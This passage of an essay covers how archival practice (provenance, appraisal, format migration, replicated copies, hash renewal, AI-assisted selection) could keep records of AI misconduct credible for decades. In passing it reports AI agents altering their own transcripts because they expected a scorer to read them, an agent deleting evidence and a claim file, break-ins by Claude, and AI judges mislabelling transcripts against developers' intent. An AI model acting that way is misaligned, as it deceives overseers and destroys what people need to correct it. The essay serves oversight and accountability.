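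Security is a more concrete concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An investigator or depositary holding several developers' transcripts would be a far more attractive target, so companies can reasonably insist on strict protection or require investigators to read the most sensitive files on company premises.

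These reasons justify hiding a working exploit or a training method, but not the fact that an agent deleted evidence or how often it did so. An agreement made in advance could allow the company to remove technical details but not the description of any misconduct, and could appoint a neutral expert to settle disputes.

The outside investigators at OpenAI were wary of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. The worry is reasonable, since a company that regrets inviting investigators can decline to do so again. But tactful wording makes it harder for readers to tell whether an incident was mild or was only described that way.

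METR sometimes resists this pressure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review while its staff were working inside Anthropic.

Examining several companies at once also weakens any one company's threat to withdraw. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and a company that dropped out of the next round would be conspicuous. Anthropic says that companies that signed a White House accord have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each company can still choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms, so an investigator who writes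 a harsh report risks losing the access needed for the next one.

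## How do archives keep records credible for decades?

Courts and investigators usually examine an incident within a few years, while the people involved can still answer questions, but a historian in 2060 will have only the files. By then the insurance broker may have closed, common software may no longer open its documents, and the hashes that protected its logs may be easy to forge. Archivists have long experience of keeping records credible after everyone involved has gone, and most of their methods suit logs fairly well. However, they have never agreed on who should decide which records to discard.

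### Origin, order and custody

Archivists start from provenance, meaning where a record came from, including who or what created it and in what activity. They keep each creator's records together and separate from anyone else's, even on the same subject. They also preserve the original order, the arrangement the creator used. Three Dutch archivists set out both rules in an 1898 manual.

Archivists keep records in their original order because a record often makes little sense without the records around it. Suppose a message on OpenAI's message board said only "worked, thanks". It would be useless to a reader who couldn't see which message it answered, and an archivist who sorted the board by topic might separate the two. Software can display digital files in any order, so preserving the original order now mostly means keeping the folder names, times and reply links that the creator's system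 relied on.

The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson made custody central to his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He defined archives as documents that formed part of a transaction and then stayed with the people responsible for it, or with their legitimate successors. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) explains that Jenkinson thought this history made archives authentic and impartial, because their creators kept them for their own use, without future historians in mind.

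This account doesn't fit AI transcripts well. OpenAI had unbroken custody of its transcripts in July 2026, but a sceptical reader distrusts the custodian at least as much as outsiders. The transcripts weren't impartial in Jenkinson's sense either, since many of the agents expected a scorer to read them and some altered them for that reason. Unbroken custody is still worth documenting, with a name, a date and a hash at each transfer, but it reassures readers only if they have some reason to trust each holder.

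### Should archivists choose what to keep?

Jenkinson wrote his manual because the First World War had produced as many records as the Public Record Office then held in total. He still thought archivists should not choose which records to keep, because the choice would involve their personal judgement and nobody could predict what later historians would need. In his view, only the office that created the records could legitimately destroy any, and it had to do so for practical reasons, without thinking about history. His "Golden Rule" was that an office should keep enough for a successor to carry on the work if an accident wiped out the entire staff.

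Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, thought the archivist's main job was appraisal, which means choosing which records to keep. Between 1930 and 1952, the federal government had created seven times as many records as it did from 1776 to 1930. Schellenberg based appraisal on two kinds of value. Records have evidential value if they show how an organisation worked and what it did. They have informational value if they contain facts about people, places or events, regardless of who recorded them.

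*The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) describes how the wartime agency that controlled American prices kept less than 1% of its programme records. The selection still covered all four of its main programmes at every level, from the national office to local ones. Schellenberg thought careful destruction helped scholars, who would otherwise have to search through masses of trivia. The archivist Hilary Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous".

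Jenkinson's rule would help a company with something to hide, because it lets the creator of the records decide which ones to destroy. It also assumes that the creator isn't thinking about later readers, and no AI company facing lawsuits could honestly claim to meet that condition. Cook (1999) notes that even archivists very friendly to Jenkinson opposed his views on appraisal.

But Schellenberg's approach ties the archive to whatever interests scholars at the time. Gerald Ham later said it made the archivist a weathervane, and Hans Booms said it required clairvoyance. Some later archivists tried to judge the importance of an institution's functions instead of the contents of its files. Duranti objected that this still amounts to judging content, because it assumes that important offices produce important records.

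For AI misconduct, a sensible compromise is to keep everything about a known incident and only a selection of routine runs. Plain text is cheap to store, so bulk, which worried Schellenberg, is a weaker reason to destroy the transcripts of a serious incident than it was to destroy paper records.

Schellenberg's most convincing argument was against replacing records with summaries. W. J. Wilson, a historian at the price-control agency, had proposed that the government could destroy most of its files once somebody had written up the important information in them. Schellenberg replied that official historians have biases and write too soon after the events, and that archivists must keep the evidence on which others can base new interpretations. Similarly, Anthropic could correct its first explanation of the Claude break-ins because it had kept the transcripts as well as its own report.

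He also noticed that important matters tend to leave worse records than unimportant ones, partly because people settle them by telephone, the "great robber of history". An AI company may decide in one short call to let a suspicious test continue, even though the test itself produces millions of lines of logs.

### Where silences come from

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot studied how historians had neglected the Haitian Revolution. His *Silencing the Past* (1995) distinguishes what happened from what people say happened, and argues that the relation between the two changes over history. In a passage that Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020) quotes, Trouillot says silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to write narratives, and when they decide afterwards what was significant.

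All four occurred in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so a source was incomplete from the start. OpenAI's first selection for the METR investigators contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators' early search for deception missed the altered transcripts, although the collection included them. The message board of May and June became significant only after the July attack, so anyone sorting the records in June might well have discarded it.

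Trouillot considered silencing an active practice bound up with power, and the gaps in these records do tend to suit the companies that held them. But the gaps in all four examples could have arisen without anyone intending them. His account is most useful as a warning that a perfect archive fixes only one of the four problems, since it can't supply a time that nobody logged or ensure that a historian runs the right search.

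### Keeping files readable

The standard model for digital archives is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which space agencies developed to keep decades of mission data usable. Someone submits a package of files, the archive converts it for storage, and readers later receive a package made from the stored version. Along with the files, the stored package must contain what a stranger would need to understand and trust them, including an explanation of the format, the provenance, links to related records, the access rules and a hash. OAIS also requires the archive to decide who its future readers will be and what it can expect them to know. A reader in 2060 may not know what a token or a tool call was, so an archive of transcripts needs a glossary.

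Archives recalculate the hashes of their files on a schedule and compare them with a stored list. If a disk has corrupted one copy, the archive replaces it with a good copy from elsewhere.

When software stops supporting a file format, an archive may convert its files to a newer one, which is called migration. This changes the bits, so the hash changes too, even if every word is the same. A simple hash check therefore can't distinguish a careful conversion from a careless one or a forgery. A careless conversion might drop the seconds from every timestamp, so that a user's "stop" at 14:07:10 and a deletion at 14:07:50 appear simultaneous.

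When an archive converts a file to a new format, the safest practice is to keep the original as well and to record both files' hashes, the software used, the date and the person who compared the files. For logs, the archive can also convert the new file back to the old format. If the result has the original hash, the conversion lost nothing.

An AI model is much harder to keep usable. Rerunning one in 2060 would take its weights, the software around it and either the old chips or a program that imitates them. Usually only the developer has the weights, so an outside archive can record the model's exact version but can't keep the model itself.

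### Why ten copies can count as one

LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) began at Stanford in 1999 to help libraries preserve electronic journals. Each library keeps a copy on its own machine. From time to time, one machine requests hashes of an article from others, each computed with a fresh random number so that none can reuse an old hash. If a large majority of those hashes differ from its own, it repairs its copy from another library's. Libraries could do the same with encrypted transcripts, because hashing a file doesn't require decrypting it.

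The system depends on different institutions controlling the copies. Suppose that each copy of the broker's incident file has a 1% chance of being lost to fire or disk failure in a year, and that each administrator's login has a 0.5% chance of being stolen or misused to delete everything it can reach. (Both figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy in a year |
|---|---|
| Three copies, one login | 1 in 200 |
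| Ten copies, one login | 1 in 200 |
| Two copies under one login, a third under another | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Three copies, three logins | About 1 in 300,000 |

If one login controls every copy, the chance of losing them all can't fall below 0.5%, however many copies there are. Adding a second login makes total loss about 65 times less likely, while adding seven more copies under the same login barely reduces the risk. PocketOS lost its database and backups to a single call because one login controlled both.

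Copies can share a funder or software as well as logins. Three copies in different countries could all be lost if the company that pays for them goes bankrupt, or if the same faulty update reaches every machine.

### Renewing hashes and signatures

Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a US government standard since 1995. They had constructed both files themselves, which is much easier than finding a match for a file somebody else wrote. Archives therefore tend to get some warning before anyone can replace their existing files. That warning helps less with records of misconduct, because a custodian who writes the record could prepare an innocent version and a damning one with the same hash.

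The remedy is to renew the evidence while the old function still works. Suppose the broker's IT contractor gets a timestamp, T1, on the SHA-256 hash of Tuesday's transcript in 2026. In 2040, cryptographers warn that SHA-256 is weakening. The archive hashes the transcript together with T1, using a newer function, and gets a second timestamp:

T2 = timestamp(H_new(transcript ‖ T1))

A reader in 2060 can use T2 to confirm that the transcript and T1 both existed in 2040. Since nobody could forge T1 then, she can also trust its date of 2026. If the archive had added T2 only after forging T1 became practical, T2 could not have confirmed the 2026 date.

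Signatures need renewal as well, and a large quantum computer would break most of those now in use. If only the signature on T1 is weakening, the archive can put a new timestamp on T1 without rereading the transcript. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to reread every file, which can take months for a large archive. An IETF standard from 2007 covers both cases. The archive also has to keep the old timestamping authority's certificates, or nobody will be able to check T1.

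### AI in the archive

Archives have more digital records than their staff can process. The Library of Virginia, the state's archive, expected its backlog to grow significantly when the governor's term ended in January 2026, and asked suppliers how AI might help. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study by Loughborough and Oxford universities, finds that government archives already use AI on emails, scans, spreadsheets and recordings.

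The main research effort is the AI phase of InterPARES, which runs from 2021 to 2026 and involves 83 universities, according to Girona City Council's *InterPARES Trust Artificial Inteligence (I Trust AI)*. One of its studies, Allegrezza's *Artificial intelligence at the service of digital archives* (2025), examines whether AI can put scattered digital records back into the groups they came from, which would help restore lost provenance. Another study, listed in UWM's *Ethical AI and Librarianship*, covers decisions on how long to keep records and when to destroy them.

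Error rates from national archives' own trials are hard to find, but they matter more than general claims that a tool is accurate, because even a low error rate can make a search miss many mentions. If software transcribes scanned pages with 2% of characters wrong, and the errors are spread evenly, the chance that all eleven letters of "Artifactory" are right is 0.98^11, or about 80%. An exact search for the name would miss about one mention in five.

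Sensitivity review, the check for private or secret material before an archive releases records, involves a different trade-off. Suppose 20,000 of a million emails are sensitive, and an AI tool flags 95% of those along with 10% of the harmless ones. Staff then have 117,000 emails to read instead of a million. But releasing the rest unread would publish 1,000 sensitive emails. Withholding everything flagged would hide 98,000 harmless emails, some of which could be evidence in an archive of misconduct.

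An archive can correct all these mistakes as long as it keeps the originals. A better model can transcribe the page again in ten years, and an archivist can rewrite a bad catalogue entry. Mistakes in selection can't be corrected, because the archive destroys what the AI rejects, and nobody can then find out how often the AI was wrong. The University of Virginia Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that AI must supplement human judgement and not replace it. That rule matters most in selection. In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, AI judges mislabelled transcripts when the developers' intended use of the label conflicted with the judges' preferences. If an archive used such labels to choose which transcripts to delete, it would also delete the evidence of the bias.

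One inexpensive precaution is to keep a random sample of the transcripts an archive rejects. Suppose an AI reader selects 100,000 of ten million routine transcripts, and the archive also keeps one in every thousand of the other 9.9 million. If a historian in 2060 finds that 20 of those 9,900 show a behaviour nobody had a name for in 2026, she can estimate that the archive discarded roughly 20,000 more. The sample will almost certainly miss an incident that happened only once, but it lets later readers check the selection.

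Schellenberg saw an advantage in archivists disagreeing about what to keep, because one archive might save what another threw away. If many archives use the same model with similar instructions to make these decisions, they will tend to discard the same things. Using different models would restore some of the protection that disagreement provides.

Archives also need to document what their tools did. InterPARES researchers call this documentation paradata. Drawing on their work, RIMPA (2025), an Australasian association for records managers, advises collecting it throughout a tool's life, including who used the tool, why and with what results. For a catalogue entry, it may be enough to record the model's version, the prompt, the date and who checked the text, since a future reader can replace the entry if its paradata are missing. A selection can't be repeated once the rejected records are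 destroyed, so the archive should also record the cut-off score, the measured error rate, a list of what it destroyed and who approved the destruction.

### Sources that disappear from the web

Much of the public record of AI incidents consists of news stories and company web pages. A 2024 Pew Research Center study cited by the Internet Archive found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Internet Archive is a non-profit library that has saved copies of web pages since 1996, but by its own analysis, its Wayback Machine had saved only about 15% of the vanished pages.

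News publishers have since begun to block the Wayback Machine because they fear AI companies will take their articles from it as training data. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 news sites in May that asked at least one of the archive's bots to stay away, up from 241 in January. Of the 382, about 93% are American and 342 are local. The New York Times has had what the Wayback Machine's director calls a "hard block" since late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. heise online's *Fighting AI training* also lists El País and Le Monde among the publishers blocking the archive.

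The true growth is probably smaller than these totals suggest, because Deck and Tameez added more bot names to their search and checked some sites by hand between the two counts. They also count a bot name that the Wayback Machine says it doesn't use, so a site that blocks only that name hasn't blocked the Wayback Machine. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports a separate count of 23 major sites, which is based on another unused name. But counts of blocked bots miss The Guardian, which lets the bot in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages. The pressure had not eased by late November, when *Dow Jones Blocks AI Bots by Default* (White, 2026) listed a report that the owner of the Wall Street Journal now blocks bots it hasn't approved. This policy would also block a web archive without an exemption.

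Publishers fear that AI companies take their articles through the Wayback Machine, but none has confirmed a case to Deck and Tameez. The fear has some basis, because The Next Web cites a 2023 analysis that found Internet Archive data in major training datasets. But the public loses more than it gains when publishers block the archive. A publisher's own website can't replace an outside copy, because the publisher can correct or delete a story without leaving a trace, and may also lose material. The Wayback Machine's director recalls a New York Times researcher telling him that the paper uses the service to find material missing from its own archives.

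Anyone writing about an incident should save each web source on the day they cite it, preferably in a format such as WARC, which stores the server's reply along with the page. A timestamped hash of the saved copy will later prove that it hasn't changed since the timestamp, but not that the site ever showed that text. A second copy saved by someone independent is therefore worth having.

### Documents that never existed

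Archives also receive requests for records that never existed, because chatbots invent references. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Important notice* warns that chatbots make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. It also says that they always produce an answer, which is too strong, since a chatbot that can search a catalogue can report finding nothing. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, and some of these questions cite invented records. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, says it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

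In a dispute over misconduct, an invented reference can look like proof of a cover-up. If a chatbot invents an internal memo about a break-in and the company can't produce it, a suspicious reader may conclude that somebody destroyed it. The Red Cross has stated that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information.

A complete public catalogue makes it easier to check whether an archive has ever held a record that someone cites. If the archive numbers its items in sequence, keeps an entry for each one it has closed or destroyed, and regularly publishes the total, anyone can see that a reference to item 5,000 is false when the total is 4,212. But a memo's absence from the catalogue doesn't show that a company never wrote it, because the company may never have deposited it.

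### The broker's incident file

Suppose the broker wants its deleted claim file to be intelligible to a stranger in 2060. It should keep the following.

| What to keep | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|
| The agent's transcript and the server's log, exactly as exported | What the agent did, and whether the two logs agree |
| The transcript service's record of outages | Whether a gap was an accident |
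| The standing instructions, request and settings in force that day | Whether the deletion broke a rule |
| The exact versions of the model and the agent software | Whether later tests used the same system |
| The contractor's prompts, her AI tools' raw output and her drafts | How she reached her findings and what she may have missed |
| Letters, emails and notes of phone calls | Who knew what, and when |
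| Ten ordinary runs by the same agent | Whether Tuesday's run was unusual |
| A list of every transfer, conversion and erasure | What has changed since 2026 |

The ordinary runs and the phone notes are the easiest records to forget. A later reader needs the ordinary runs to tell a rare lapse from a habit, but someone investigating a deletion has little use for ten runs in which nothing went wrong. A phone call leaves no record of what people said unless one of them writes it down.

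The contractor should export the logs in their original order before the normal deletion date, and store the customer's personal details separately so the broker can erase them. The file would probably fit on a memory stick, so the broker can easily give copies to its insurer and its lawyers, each under their own login. The broker should also name whoever will take over the file if the business closes.

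Based on Jenkinson's Golden Rule, the broker can test the file by giving it to someone who had no part in the case and asking her whether the agent broke its instructions. Any question she has to ask the contractor points to something missing from the file, and in 2026 the contractor can still add it.
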